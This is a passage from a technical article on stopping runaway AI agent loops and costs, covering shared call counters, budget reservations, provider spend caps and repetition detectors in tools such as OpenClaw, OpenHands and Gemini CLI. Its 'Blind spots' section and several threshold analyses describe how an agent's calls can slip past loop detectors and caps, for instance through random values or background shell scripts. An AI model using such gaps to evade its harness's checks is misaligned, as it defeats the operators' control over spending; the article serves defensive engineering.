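besides the supervisor's own. If the setting means three retries after the first attempt, there are four attempts and 1,000 calls.

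With the token counts from the earlier worked example and caching on Fable 5.2, 750 calls cost about $17, which most operators could accept. But if the supervisor also has 25 turns and can start 10 children per turn, the children can make 18,750 calls for about $427, even though no individual limit is higher than 25. If any level has no limit, the total is also unlimited, so ten children that each use the bisheng wrapper could run indefinitely, whatever their turn limits are.

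How an agent delegates work affects the turn count. In OpenAI's SDK, a handoff means another agent takes over within the same loop, so both agents share one turn limit. An agent called as a tool runs its own loop, and the calling agent uses only one turn because a turn includes its tool calls.

A depth limit does not restrict how many children each parent can start. *Infinite recursion protection*, from the app builder Bubble, describes a depth limit that counts how many times in a row automated workflows schedule themselves or each other. If each workflow starts 10 others, the next three generations contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 workflows.

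The simplest remedy is one call counter for the whole task, which every agent and retry has to use. With a limit of 300, the task stops after 300 calls, however the agents divide the work. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that frameworks set a default budget and pass it along the whole feedback path. In an existing project, an engineer can at least multiply the limits along each path and compare the result with what the task should need.

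### Input that keeps a loop going

A loop that always ended in testing can still run away on different input. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the agent's code or settings but can send it ordinary input, such as a request, a document, a link or a support ticket. This input can affect what the model writes, what a tool returns or which errors occur. If one of these decides whether the loop continues, the attacker has some control over the bill. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, included this kind of problem as "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten for language model applications.

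A runaway loop doesn't require an attacker. In the accounting incident, one corrupted value was enough. The limit has to hold whether the input is malicious or broken, so it should depend on something the input can't influence, such as a counter in the harness.

To test this without finding the bad input, an engineer can replace the model with a small program that requests the same tool every time. A low limit, such as the 5 steps in the krishnaik.in lesson, makes the test quick. If the limit covers the loop, the run stops after the expected number of calls. The replacement has to go where the program contacts the provider, because replacing the whole bisheng wrapper would also remove the loop. A second version that returns only malformed text would expose retry loops like the one in LiteRAG.

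## Cap spending so that the agent cannot exceed it

To cap spending, the harness has to track what calls cost, because a limit on the number of calls limits the bill only if each call has a known maximum price. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with a retry loop and a budget of $0.0054. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and only a framework's step limit as a guard, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the budget. That was less than ten cents, but at the same ratio a $50 budget would lead to a bill of about $700.

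### Alerts, late caps and reservations

Unlike alerts, caps stop an agent, but they differ in when they act. A late cap adds up the cost of finished calls and blocks the next one once the total has crossed the limit. With a reservation, the harness calculates the most a call could cost before making it, and refuses the call if that amount might exceed the remaining budget.

Late caps are common because the exact price of a call is known only after the response. *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a late cap for each agent session in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes calls on to many providers. If an agent makes one call at a time, its spending can exceed a late cap by at most the cost of the last call.

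A cap that stops an agent only after it crosses the limit can still let it spend many times that limit. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, reports a test at the software company Orbyt Labs with a ceiling of one cent. The ceiling stopped the control runs only after their estimated costs had reached about $0.48 and $0.40, or 48 and 40 times the limit. These are usage estimates under a subscription, so nobody was billed for them. Bartak concedes that the test protocol wrongly called this ceiling a reservation, since the records show that it stopped the runs after they had crossed it. An overshoot of 47 cents would be less than 1% of a $50 budget, so a late cap may be good enough for a single agent whose calls are cheap compared with its budget.

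### How reservation works

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives complete code for a reservation. Let B be the budget, S the money already spent and R the money reserved for calls under way. For each call, the harness does the following:

1. It counts the input tokens and multiplies them by the highest input price that could apply. It adds the largest permitted output at the output price. The sum is the call's maximum cost, m.
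2. It admits the call only if S + R + m ≤ B.
3. If it admits the call, it adds m to R and sends the request.
4. When the response arrives, it subtracts m from R and adds the actual cost to S.

S + R starts at zero, and the second step keeps it from exceeding B. Settlement replaces m with the actual cost, which is no higher than m, so spending stays within the budget.

In OpenAI's example, with invented prices, an agent has $0.02 to answer a support ticket. Its first call has 1,200 input tokens and may produce up to 250 output tokens, so it could cost up to $0.0146, but it costs $0.01. The next call could also cost up to $0.0146, and only $0.01 is left, so the harness blocks it.

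The guarantee holds only if the maximum is calculated correctly. Khan warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its answer, on top of the output limit in the request. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* states that OpenAI's output limit includes reasoning tokens. The harness also needs the right prices, including any surcharge for long prompts. OpenAI's controller blocks the run if a charge exceeds its reservation, because the calculation must have been wrong.

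### Parallel agents

Suppose a team of agents has a budget of $50 and has spent $49.90. Twenty agents are each about to make a call that could cost $0.80. With a late cap, each agent checks the total, finds it below $50 and makes its call. The final bill can be as high as

$49.90 + 20 × $0.80 = $65.90.

With reservation, the first agent's request fails because adding $0.80 to the $49.90 already spent would bring the total to $50.70, which exceeds the cap. The other requests fail for the same reason, and the bill stays at $49.90.

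Checking the maximum cost without reserving it would also have worked here, but only by luck. If the team had already spent $49.00, each agent would calculate a total of $49.80 and proceed, and the bill could reach $65.00. With reservation, the first agent's $0.80 counts against the second, so only one call goes out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, separates a preflight check, which sets no money aside, from a reservation, which does.

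The check and the reservation have to be a single operation, or two agents can both pass the check before either reserves anything. Khan reproduced this race with child agents that shared a budget. They overspent in all 30 trials without a lock and in none with a properly locked Python counter. The trials were nearly identical, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones, but the race follows from the order of operations and would occur with any model. Khan's remedy is a library written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a child agent. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

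A lock protects only one process. When Microsoft tested TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs, a research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes under a shared budget of $2. Each process kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft moved the count into a shared ledger. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy before each call and updates the ledger afterwards, which saves a network round trip, but parallel calls can still overshoot the budget somewhat. OpenAI recommends a shared store that checks and reserves budget in one operation.

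### Calls with an unknown outcome

If a call times out, the harness doesn't know whether the provider will charge for it, so returning the reserved money can let the agent exceed its cap. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that A is dead and refunds A's share. B spends the refund, and then A's payment completes, so the workers have made three payments on a budget for two. Zhu and Wang's rule is to keep the money reserved until there is proof of what happened, however long that takes.

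OpenAI's controller follows this rule strictly. If it cannot confirm a charge, it keeps the reservation and ends the run permanently. It also requires the client library's automatic retries to be off, because otherwise one reservation could cover two charges.

Ending the run is a harsh response for a long task. If one call in 1,000 times out, a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of finishing without a timeout. *Agent libOS* instead records the maximum as spent when it has no better measurement. A harness that does this can continue the run and stay within the budget, though it may count money that it never spent.

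### What reservation costs

Reserving each call's maximum cost blocks some calls that would have fit within the budget. In OpenAI's example, the second call would have cost $0.01, exactly what remained, if it had used as many tokens as the first. It was refused, so half of the $0.02 budget went unused. If an agent makes one call at a time, the amount left when it stops is always less than the next call's maximum cost. That can be a large share of a $0.02 budget, but with calls of up to $0.80 it is less than 1.6% of a $50 budget.

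Overestimates matter more when many agents work in parallel. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. A version that adapted to earlier calls reserved a median of 2.11 times the cost. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

Caching can make the gap between reserved and actual cost much larger, because the cache entry may no longer exist and the harness has to reserve enough to write it again. For a step on Fable 5.2 with a 100,000-token prompt and a limit of 2,000 output tokens, the harness has to reserve $1.08 at the five-minute cache-write price. If the cache holds all but 1,000 tokens and the model writes 200, the step costs about $0.04. Twenty such agents would have to reserve $21.60 for calls that cost less than $1 altogether, so a $20 budget would cover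 the reservations for only 18 of them.

The harness can avoid most of these refusals by waiting. If S + m is more than B, the call cannot fit, and the harness should refuse it. If S + R + m is more than B but S + m is not, the call may fit once other calls have settled. In the example, the remaining two agents would wait a few seconds for the first 18 to release their reservations.

TokenOps can also lower the output limit when the next call's maximum does not fit the budget. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has. Microsoft reports that in 27 scored trials, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 without cost control to $0.014 with TokenOps, and the share of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. Runs that succeeded after crossing the cap did not count as successes, so the figures don't show how often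 TokenOps stopped runs that were worth spending more on.

### Budgets for child agents

When an agent starts other agents, the simplest arrangement is to give each one a share of its budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the child agents' shares to total no more than the parent's budget. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves a child's limit out of what the parent has left, so an agent and all its descendants stay within the first agent's limit.

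Fixed shares can cause false halts. Suppose a parent divides $50 equally among 20 children, giving each $2.50. Nineteen of them need $1 each and one needs $6. The whole job needs $25, half the budget, but the harness stops the child that needs $6 when it reaches $2.50.

A shared budget avoids this, but one runaway child can use it all up before its siblings finish. A harness can combine the two by giving all the children a shared budget of $50 and limiting each child to $10. The individual limits add up to $200, but every call must also fit within the shared $50. Docker's *Budget* describes settings for this combination in Docker's agent software, with a ceiling on the total spending of all agents in a run and named budgets for particular agents.

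Sharing a budget requires all agents to reach the same ledger. If two groups of agents lose their connection and both are still allowed to spend the last shared dollar, they may spend it twice. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can safely keep spending while cut off only if each group already has money that no other group can use. Fixed shares are therefore the better choice for agents that must keep working through a network failure.

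### Limits on the rate of spending

A budget of $500 for a run does not determine whether the agent spends it in a week or in a minute. A limit on the rate gives people time to react. One way to set it is a token bucket, which (despite the name) can also hold money. The bucket starts with b dollars and refills at r dollars per hour, up to b. Each call takes out its cost, and a call that finds too little money waits. Over t hours the agent can spend at most

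b + r·t.

With a $20 bucket that refills at $10 an hour, an agent can spend at most $100 in an eight-hour night and needs at least 48 hours to spend $500. The accounting agent, at over $50,000 an hour, would have emptied the bucket in less than two seconds and spent at most $30 in its first hour, if the bucket covered every paid service it used.

A healthy run that hits a rate limit slows down but doesn't have to stop, though the delay can be unacceptable. In the earlier worked example, a hundred subagents that each take 200 steps cost $778 and finish in about half an hour. The same bucket would stretch their work to more than three days, so an operator who plans such a burst has to raise the rate beforehand.

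Providers' ordinary rate limits are too high to serve as spending limits. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Fable 5.2 accepts 500,000 uncached input tokens and produces up to 100,000 output tokens per minute, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. At five-minute cache-write prices, that comes to $540 an hour, or $4,320 on the Scale tier. Tokens read from the cache do not count towards the limit, although they make up most of the cost of a long run. Anthropic also has ramp limits, which cap how quickly an organisation's use of a model can grow from minute to minute. These may slow a rapid increase in subagents, but they exclude cache reads too.

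Limits on spending per unit of time are starting to appear. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google added a section to its documentation on spend-based rate limits, which depend on a customer's billing history. An individual's proposal on the website of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes an agent with an allowance of $10 for the next 60 seconds, which sellers could verify before accepting payment.

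### What the providers enforce

Model providers offer caps of their own, which also cover calls that bypass the harness. The main controls in current official documentation are these:

| Control | Scope | Period | Response at the limit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard spend limit | organisation, project or API key | month | error 429 with a code naming the limit | slight overshoot before enforcement |
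| Anthropic spend limit set by the customer | organisation or workspace | month | error 400 | default workspace's limit may miss some usage |
| Gemini API project spend cap | project | month | error 429, RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED | delay of about 10 minutes, longer for agent sessions |
| Google Cloud spend cap | one service in one project | month | pauses new usage | calls under way finish, rented machines keep charging |
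| Azure gateway token limit | any key the operator chooses | minute, or hour to year | error 429 for the rate, 403 for the quota | counts tokens, and parallel calls can overshoot |

OpenAI offers both alerts and hard limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit stops traffic only if the customer also switches on "Enforce a hard limit". In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI* that a new project limit, which was supposed to reject further requests, finally made public demos safe from accidental bankruptcy (Willison, 2024). Later, a user wrote in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support had confirmed the limits were only notifications and the documentation was wrong. Hard limits have since returned. An operator can check the current behaviour by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test project and deliberately exceeding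 it.

Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on its three standard tiers, and customers can set lower limits for the organisation or for a workspace within it. The organisation's limit covers usage from Anthropic's hosted agents, Claude Managed Agents, but a limit on the default workspace might not count or stop that usage. Companies that route Claude through Anthropic's own gateway can also set daily, weekly or monthly caps per developer (*Claude apps gateway spend limits*). The gateway blocks a developer's next request after they have passed the cap.

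Google's caps rely on delayed billing data. Google's *Billing* puts the delay at up to about ten minutes for the Gemini API and warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may exceed a project's cap. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says customers are responsible for the excess. Ten minutes would cost about $45 at the DN42 scan's rate of $272 an hour and more than $8,000 at the accounting agent's rate.

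A provider's cap can also block requests before spending reaches it. In the forum thread *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reported about 15 hours of refused requests while the account page showed only ¥9,089 of usage. The cause is unknown.

Azure's control is part of a gateway that companies put in front of their models. The operator can choose which calls share a counter, so the gateway could limit tokens per run if the harness sends a run's identifier with each call. The other caps in the table cover a whole month, which includes many runs. The gateway gets the exact token count only from the response, so simultaneous calls can exceed the limit. Each regional gateway also keeps its own count, so an agent that uses three regions could get three quotas.

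A spending cap in a company's own gateway depends on how that gateway is set up. LiteLLM reads past spending from a database, and without one its budgets are not enforced, according to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*. The global budget then lets calls through without raising an error.

### A 92-hour run past a cap

The forum thread *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* describes a much larger failure. A user gave a document of about 65,000 tokens to Deep Research Max, a research agent that Google runs on its own servers. The user set a cap of €1, then raised it to €8. The attempts ended in an error message and the account showed no charges, so the user turned off the key. Four days later, the user received an email saying that the cap had paused the service. By then the account was €138 overdue, and Google had billed more than 26 million input tokens, about 400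 times the length of the document.

This is one user's account, although others in the thread also reported runs that stayed in progress indefinitely. A ten-minute delay cannot explain the bill, because €138 over 92 hours averages €1.50 an hour, or about 25 cents per ten minutes. The charges apparently counted toward the cap only after the run ended. Google refunded part of the bill, but the user still had to pay about €18, in addition to the €8 already in the account.

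The loop ran inside Google's service, so the user had no harness that could have counted the calls. Reservation doesn't work there either unless the provider states a maximum price for the whole task. OpenAI's example controller likewise excludes agent runs managed on OpenAI's servers.

### The wallet that refilled itself

A prepaid balance limits an agent to the money already in it, unless the balance refills automatically. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, spent about $1,000 on an agent in one weekend. He had given it a wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. Churchill (2026) retells the story from Fortune's report in *The token wallet that refilled itself* and points out that an empty wallet would have been the only signal to stop the agent overnight.

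Google recommends automatic refills for Gemini so that service doesn't stop, but it also offers a monthly limit on them. With $100 in the account and a $300 refill limit, an agent can spend about $400 in a month, plus whatever it spends between using up the balance and being cut off. Google notes that this delay can push the balance below zero.

### The error the agent receives

When a provider refuses a call, the harness has to determine whether waiting will help. Harnesses commonly retry after error 429, which usually means too many requests arrived in a short time. Several spending caps also return 429, and in that case retrying fails until someone raises the limit or the month ends.

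When a spending cap blocks a request, OpenAI returns a code such as project_spend_limit_exceeded. Anthropic returns error 400 for most limits the customer sets, and error 429 with the code enforced_spend_limit_reached for the tier's cap. That second response lacks the "retry-after" field, which normally gives the number of seconds to wait. Google uses RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED for both its monthly caps and its spend-based rate limits, so the harness also has to read the message to tell them apart. Azure's gateway can return a wait time even when a quota is exhausted, and for a monthly quota that wait could be weeks.

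After a rate-limit error, the harness should wait for the time specified in the response, and limit both the number of retries and the total waiting time. After a spending error, it should save its work, end the run and report which limit it reached. The model can't do any of this because the provider has just refused to run it. If the agent is supposed to write a final summary, the harness needs its own budget that runs out before the provider's cap is reached. Agents should also have a separate project or workspace, because otherwise a runaway agent that reaches the cap shuts down the company's other services.

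### Purchases outside the token bill

A token cap covers only what the agent reads and writes. If the agent has credentials for a cloud platform, it can rent a machine with a 50-token command, and the machine's cost appears on another company's bill. The DN42 agent could therefore run up $6,531 regardless of what its tokens cost. Even the model provider's own services can fall outside the cap. OpenAI's controller leaves out hosted tools such as web search, which can carry a separate charge for each call.

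Cloud platforms' own caps close only part of this gap. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, its caps cover four services, including the Gemini API, but not ordinary virtual machines, and they leave existing machines and storage running. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a minor secondary source, AWS has monthly limits that pause a whole project. In October 2026, these limits were available only to some customers.

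The harness can reserve budget for a purchase if the purchase has a maximum cost. For a rented machine, this is the hourly price multiplied by the longest time it may run, so a $3-an-hour machine that shuts down automatically after four hours requires a $12 reservation. Without a shutdown time there is no maximum, and the harness should refuse the order. The agent must also be unable to buy anything without a reservation. The harness can hold the cloud credentials and give the agent a tool that requests a machine, so every order passes through the same budget check.

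## Detect repeated actions

An agent stuck in a loop may waste its whole budget before a spending cap stops it, but a repetition detector can stop it after a few calls. The detector is ordinary code in the harness, so running it takes very little compute. It reduces each tool call to a short fingerprint, stores the recent fingerprints and counts how many match.

### Build a fingerprint

Models usually write the arguments of a tool call in JSON, a text format with named fields. The same request can appear with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a comparison of the raw text would then find no match. The harness can build a more reliable fingerprint in four steps:

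1. Parse the arguments, sort the fields by name and write them out again in a fixed format. Lists keep their order, because the order may matter.
2. Remove volatile fields, such as a request number or the current time, which change from call to call without changing what the call does.
3. Hash the tool name and the remaining arguments. A hash function turns text of any length into a code of fixed length, and identical texts always give identical codes.
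4. After the call, remove volatile details from the observation and hash it separately.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, works much like this. The original detector, which akramcodez and gumadeiras contributed in *feat*, hashes the arguments with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Each hash has 64 characters even if the arguments have 20,000, so the history stays small.

The second step requires some knowledge of each tool. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, documents its loop detector in *Doom-Loop Detection*. The detector's loopKey setting lets developers define what counts as the same call. In one example, a search tool trims spaces at the ends of a query and ignores capitalization, so "Cats" and " cats " match. In another, a shell command's fingerprint includes the command and the folder it runs in, but leaves out a field that only controls how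 much the command prints. Trimming spaces would be a mistake for a tool that edits Python files, because indentation changes what a Python program does.

Including irrelevant details in a fingerprint can make repeated calls look different, so the detector misses the loop. Too little detail makes different calls look alike. For example, if the fingerprint contains only the tool name, an agent that reads 20 different files appears to be stuck.

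If the model writes invalid JSON, the harness can hash the raw text instead. OpenRouter counts these malformed calls too, because a model that keeps sending the same one is stuck in a loop.

Observations need similar cleaning. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the detector compares a shell command's status, exit code and output, and whether it timed out. It ignores the duration, process number, session number and working directory. For outgoing messages, it removes the message number and the time. Removing these details can only make results more alike, so the detector can recognise an agent that keeps sending the same message, although the documentation says the removal keeps one "sent" result from looking identical to another.

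The harness also has to fingerprint the same version of a call when it records the call and when it records the result. In OpenClaw's original code, a plug-in could rewrite a call's arguments before the tool ran. When one did, the detector stored the call under the old arguments and its result under the new ones. It couldn't match the two, so it warned about the repeated call but never blocked it.

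### The call alone, or the call and its observation

A detector that compares only the calls gives false alarms in programming work. An agent that repairs code runs the same tests after every edit, and the tenth run may come just before success. If the detector also compares the observation, the runs no longer match once the number of failing tests changes. But then a trivial change can hide a real loop. Many test programs print how long they took, and "finished in 3.42 s" has a different hash from "finished in 3.39 s".

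OpenClaw warns when an agent repeats a call with the same arguments, and blocks the call only if the results have also been identical.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, also compares calls and observations, but it includes the model's "thought", the text the model writes before a call. An agent could therefore repeat the same call undetected if it writes "Let me check again" before one call and "I'll verify this once more" before the next. An engineer who copies this rule should probably leave the thought out.

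Even a perfect match doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. In OpenHands' example, a user asks the agent to list a folder five times with the same command, and the detector flags the agent as stuck after the fourth.

### Repeated errors and repeated text

A call that keeps failing is stronger evidence of a loop than one that keeps succeeding, so some detectors allow fewer repeats when a call fails. OpenHands flags an agent after the same action leads to three errors, or to four identical results otherwise. If the accounting agent had repeated one failing call at $3.33 each time, this rule would have flagged it after about $10. But the agent may have varied its attempts, and the rule would then have missed them.

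*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient harness. It sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row, but ends the run only after eight identical failed calls in a row. The agent that keeps searching for "refund policy" would get one reminder and could then continue until the 300-step limit. The reminder reads "you already have this result", which can be false because the harness compares only the calls, and the latest result may be new. All the experiments used the same detector, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

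A low error threshold can also stop an agent during a brief outage. If a server needs 30 seconds to restart and the agent retries every five seconds, the agent reaches a three-error limit before the server is back. The harness can avoid this by waiting longer between retries.

Some loops contain no tool calls. OpenHands flags an agent that sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress. OpenRouter looks for a phrase that repeats at the end of a response, and for a response identical to the previous one. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also checks for repeated sentences. It tracks whether the text is inside a code block, presumably because normal code often contains similar lines (Google, 2025).

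### Streaks, windows and cycles

The simplest detector counts identical calls in a row. Gemini CLI stores a fingerprint of the last call and a counter. An identical call raises the counter, any other call restarts it, and the detector trips at five. Gemini CLI applies this rule first and later uses a model to look for less obvious loops. Qwen Code, a coding agent derived from Gemini CLI, keeps the limit of five even when the user skips the other loop checks. Its developers acknowledge that a legitimate workflow that makes five identical calls in a row would now hit the limit.

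*Module loop_guard* documents another agent's loop detector, which uses Gemini CLI's approach because it is simple. The documentation also states that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead, though this may have changed.

A single different call ends a streak, so an agent that searches, writes a note, repeats the search and writes another note never has a streak longer than one. A window avoids this by counting matches among the last N calls, whatever comes between them. The coding agent Crush uses a window of ten steps and trips when more than five are identical, according to the tests in a code change titled *fix*.

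Windows miss longer cycles. If an agent repeats a cycle of p different calls, each call fills about N/p places in the window. A rule that requires m matches can therefore trip only if

p ≤ N/m.

For Crush, N is 10 and m is 6, so p can be at most 1.67. An agent that strictly alternates between two steps never triggers the rule, because the window holds only five of each.

OpenClaw keeps a history of 30 calls, and it warns when the same call appears 10 times and blocks at 20. A separate detector covers alternation between two calls by checking whether both keep returning the same results. An agent that cycles through three calls would get warnings but no block, because each call appears only 10 times in the history. An agent that cycles through four would get neither.

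OpenClaw's final breaker trips at 30 repeats without progress. In the original code, the detector counts only the repeated call, but other calls still take up places in the 30-call history, so the breaker can trip only if all 30 calls are the same. OpenClaw suggests raising this threshold or shortening the history if the detector stops healthy runs. If the current version still counts this way, raising the threshold without lengthening the history would disable the breaker. A history of fewer than 20 calls would likewise prevent the detector from blocking any identical repeats.

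For longer cycles, the harness can test directly whether the latest calls consist of one block repeated r times. It compares each of the last (r − 1)·p fingerprints with the one p places earlier. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, which describes a guard for a Python agent library, flags the pattern A-B-A-B, which is a block of two calls repeated twice. Testing for three repetitions of every cycle of up to ten calls takes

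2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110

comparisons per step, which is trivial next to a model call. One unusual call breaks the pattern, so the test works best alongside a window.

Context compression can also cause repetition, because the model may repeat a call that the summary leaves out. The harness should therefore store the fingerprints outside the model's history. After OpenClaw compresses an overflowing history and retries, an extra guard checks the next three calls and ends the run if all three are identical and return identical results. This guard is on by default, although the main detector is off. OpenClaw recommends the main detector for smaller models and says the strongest ones rarely need it, but gives no figures.

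### Rules in current tools

The thresholds differ widely:

| Tool | What has to match | How it counts | When it trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | call, thought and observation | latest events since the last user message | 4 identical pairs, 3 errors, 3 messages or 6 alternations |
| Gemini CLI | call | streak | 5 identical calls |
| OpenClaw | call for a warning, call and observation for a block | window of 30 calls | warning at 10, block at 20, breaker at 30 |
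| OpenRouter | call, or the fields that loopKey selects | separate streak for each tool | note at 2, block at 3, end of run at 6 |
| Crush | step | window of 10 steps | more than 5 identical steps |
| Vstorm | call | streak or alternation | 3 identical calls, or A-B-A-B |
| Fan and colleagues | call | streak | reminder at 5, end of run at 8 failures |

The OpenHands and Vstorm detectors are on by default. OpenRouter's is off by default, and the table shows the values OpenRouter recommends for developers who turn it on.

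OpenRouter's counting is unusual in two respects. If the model requests five identical searches at once, they count as one, because the model made all five requests before seeing a result. A harness that counted each of them would trip a limit of five in a single step. OpenRouter also keeps a separate streak for each tool, which resets when the model calls that tool with different arguments but not when it calls other tools. This catches a repeated search that alternates with note-taking, which a simple streak would miss. An agent that uses one tool to switch a setting on and off still goes undetected, because the arguments change every time.

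### Three rules on the same run

In this hypothetical run, an agent repairs a program and then gets stuck on a search. It writes no text before its calls, and the guards only record when they would act, so the run continues. The first call counts as one for OpenRouter.

| Step | Call | Observation | OpenHands | Gemini CLI | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run tests | 3 tests fail | | | |
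| 2 | edit file, change 1 | saved | | | |
| 3 | run tests | 2 tests fail | | | note |
| 4 | edit file, change 2 | saved | | | |
| 5 | run tests | 1 test fails | | | **block** |
| 6 | search "timeout setting" | two results | | | |
| 7 | same search | same results | | | note |
| 8 | same search | same results | | | **block** |
| 9 | same search | same results | **trips** | | block |
| 10 | same search | same results | trips | **trips** | block |
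| 11 | same search | same results | trips | trips | **end of run** |
| 12 | same search | same results | trips | trips | end of run |

OpenRouter catches the useless search first, at step 8, but it has already blocked a useful test run at step 5. The edits don't reset the streak because they use another tool. If the agent had made its edits through the same shell tool as the tests, the changed arguments would have reset the streak. A developer can exempt the test tool, or write a loopKey function that includes the number of edits so far in the key. With the second option, repeated tests on unchanged code still count.

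OpenHands raises no false alarm here because the test results keep changing, and Gemini CLI raises none because the edits interrupt the streak of repeated calls. But both detect the repeated searches only when they are consecutive. If the agent had listed a folder at step 9 and then resumed searching, neither would have tripped by step 12, when OpenRouter would have ended the run. OpenClaw's detector wouldn't warn in either version, because it waits until an agent has made the same call ten times.

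### Polling a slow job

An agent that starts a 40-minute build may check every minute whether it has finished, making the same call and getting the answer "still running" each time. This is correct behaviour, but with the recommended settings, OpenRouter would block the third check. OpenHands would flag the agent at the fourth check, and Gemini CLI's rule would trip at the fifth, four minutes after the first.

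Polling makes sense because something outside the agent can change the answer. A build will eventually finish, whereas a company's refund policy is unlikely to change between two searches ten seconds apart. The harness can't detect this difference from the calls alone, so a developer has to specify which tools are for polling.

OpenClaw has a list of its own polling calls and treats new output from the job as progress. In one of the original tests, an agent polls 25 times and the detector never blocks it, because the output changes each time. A job that prints nothing is harder. The original code suggests waiting 5 seconds after the first check without new output, then 10, then 30, then 60 seconds each time. If the agent follows this schedule, the detector blocks the 21st check, which comes

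5 + 10 + 30 + 17 × 60 = 1,065 seconds

after the first, or about 18 minutes. The silent 40-minute build would still be running.

With OpenRouter, a developer can make the detector ignore a status tool by setting `loopKey` to `false`. This prevents false halts but also removes the protection against a job that hangs forever, so the tool needs a maximum waiting time based on how long the job should take. Including the time in the tool's output is a poor solution because the output would change even if the job had hung.

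It is often better to use a tool that waits in ordinary code and returns only when the job has finished or the deadline has passed, so the whole wait takes one step. With the 100,000-token prompt from the earlier caching example, resuming after an hour costs about $1.00 because the five-minute cache entry has expired. Checking every minute for an hour costs about $1.20 in cache reads, while checking every ten minutes costs about $6.00 because the entry expires before each check. The waiting tool saves little compared with checking every minute, but it lets the developer keep strict repetition limits without an exception for polling.

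### Blind spots

A model can make every call look new by adding a fresh timestamp or a random value. OpenRouter lists this as a loop its default comparison misses, and recommends a loopKey that selects only the fields that matter. The developer first has to know which field is changing, and a log of the raw arguments helps because near-identical calls are easy to spot when listed together.

Reworded searches are harder to catch. "Refund policy", "policy on refunds" and "how do refunds work" have different fingerprints, even if you ignore capitals and spaces. If all three return the same paragraphs, hashes of the observations alone would match. But 20 successful edits may also all return "saved", so this test only suits tools whose results carry information.

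Other repetitions never reach the detector. An agent can write a shell script that contacts a server in an endless loop, and the harness receives only one tool call. The detector misses the loop in the bisheng wrapper for a similar reason. OpenRouter can count repeated web searches that run on its own servers, but it excludes calls that a developer's own code executes and calls to OpenRouter's built-in task tool.

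A loop can also extend over several runs or agents. OpenClaw counts repeats within one run so that a scheduled job doesn't inherit old counts. An agent that starts every ten minutes and makes the same five useless calls each time can therefore make 720 of them a day without reaching the warning threshold. When two agents keep returning a draft to each other, each agent's detector records only half of the exchange. To catch such loops, the harness needs a counter that all runs and agents share.

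## Detect lack of progress when the actions differ

An agent may search for the refund policy in three different wordings and learn nothing after the first. A repetition detector misses this because no action repeats, so the harness also needs evidence of whether the agent is making progress. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the run, but no agent used it. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often similar evidence turns up in runs that succeed.

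### Track the state of the environment

An agent can take different actions and still leave everything as it was. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from recorded runs, therefore compares states. A state is the condition of whatever the agent is working on, such as the position in a game or the picture on a screen. TIDE treats a run as a sequence of states linked by actions.

A cycle is a stretch of this path that ends in the state where it began and passes through no state twice on the way. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A loop is a cycle that immediately repeats the previous one, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is

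(actions in repeated cycles) / (all actions in the run).

The first return to an old state doesn't count because it can be useful. A programmer who undoes a failed change is back at an earlier state but can now try something else. Suppose an agent makes four useful changes and then switches a setting on and off four times. Each on-off pair is a two-action cycle, and the last three pairs repeat the first, so 6 of the 12 actions count and the loop ratio is 50%.

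*TIDE* measured 17 models in five text environments. Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its actions in loops in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2% in any environment. Larger models usually looped less, but the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Instruct looped more in FrozenLake than the 4-billion one (37.7% against 32.0%). Agents that work through a screen had more trouble with loops. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 1.4% of its actions in loops on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% on another. These models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

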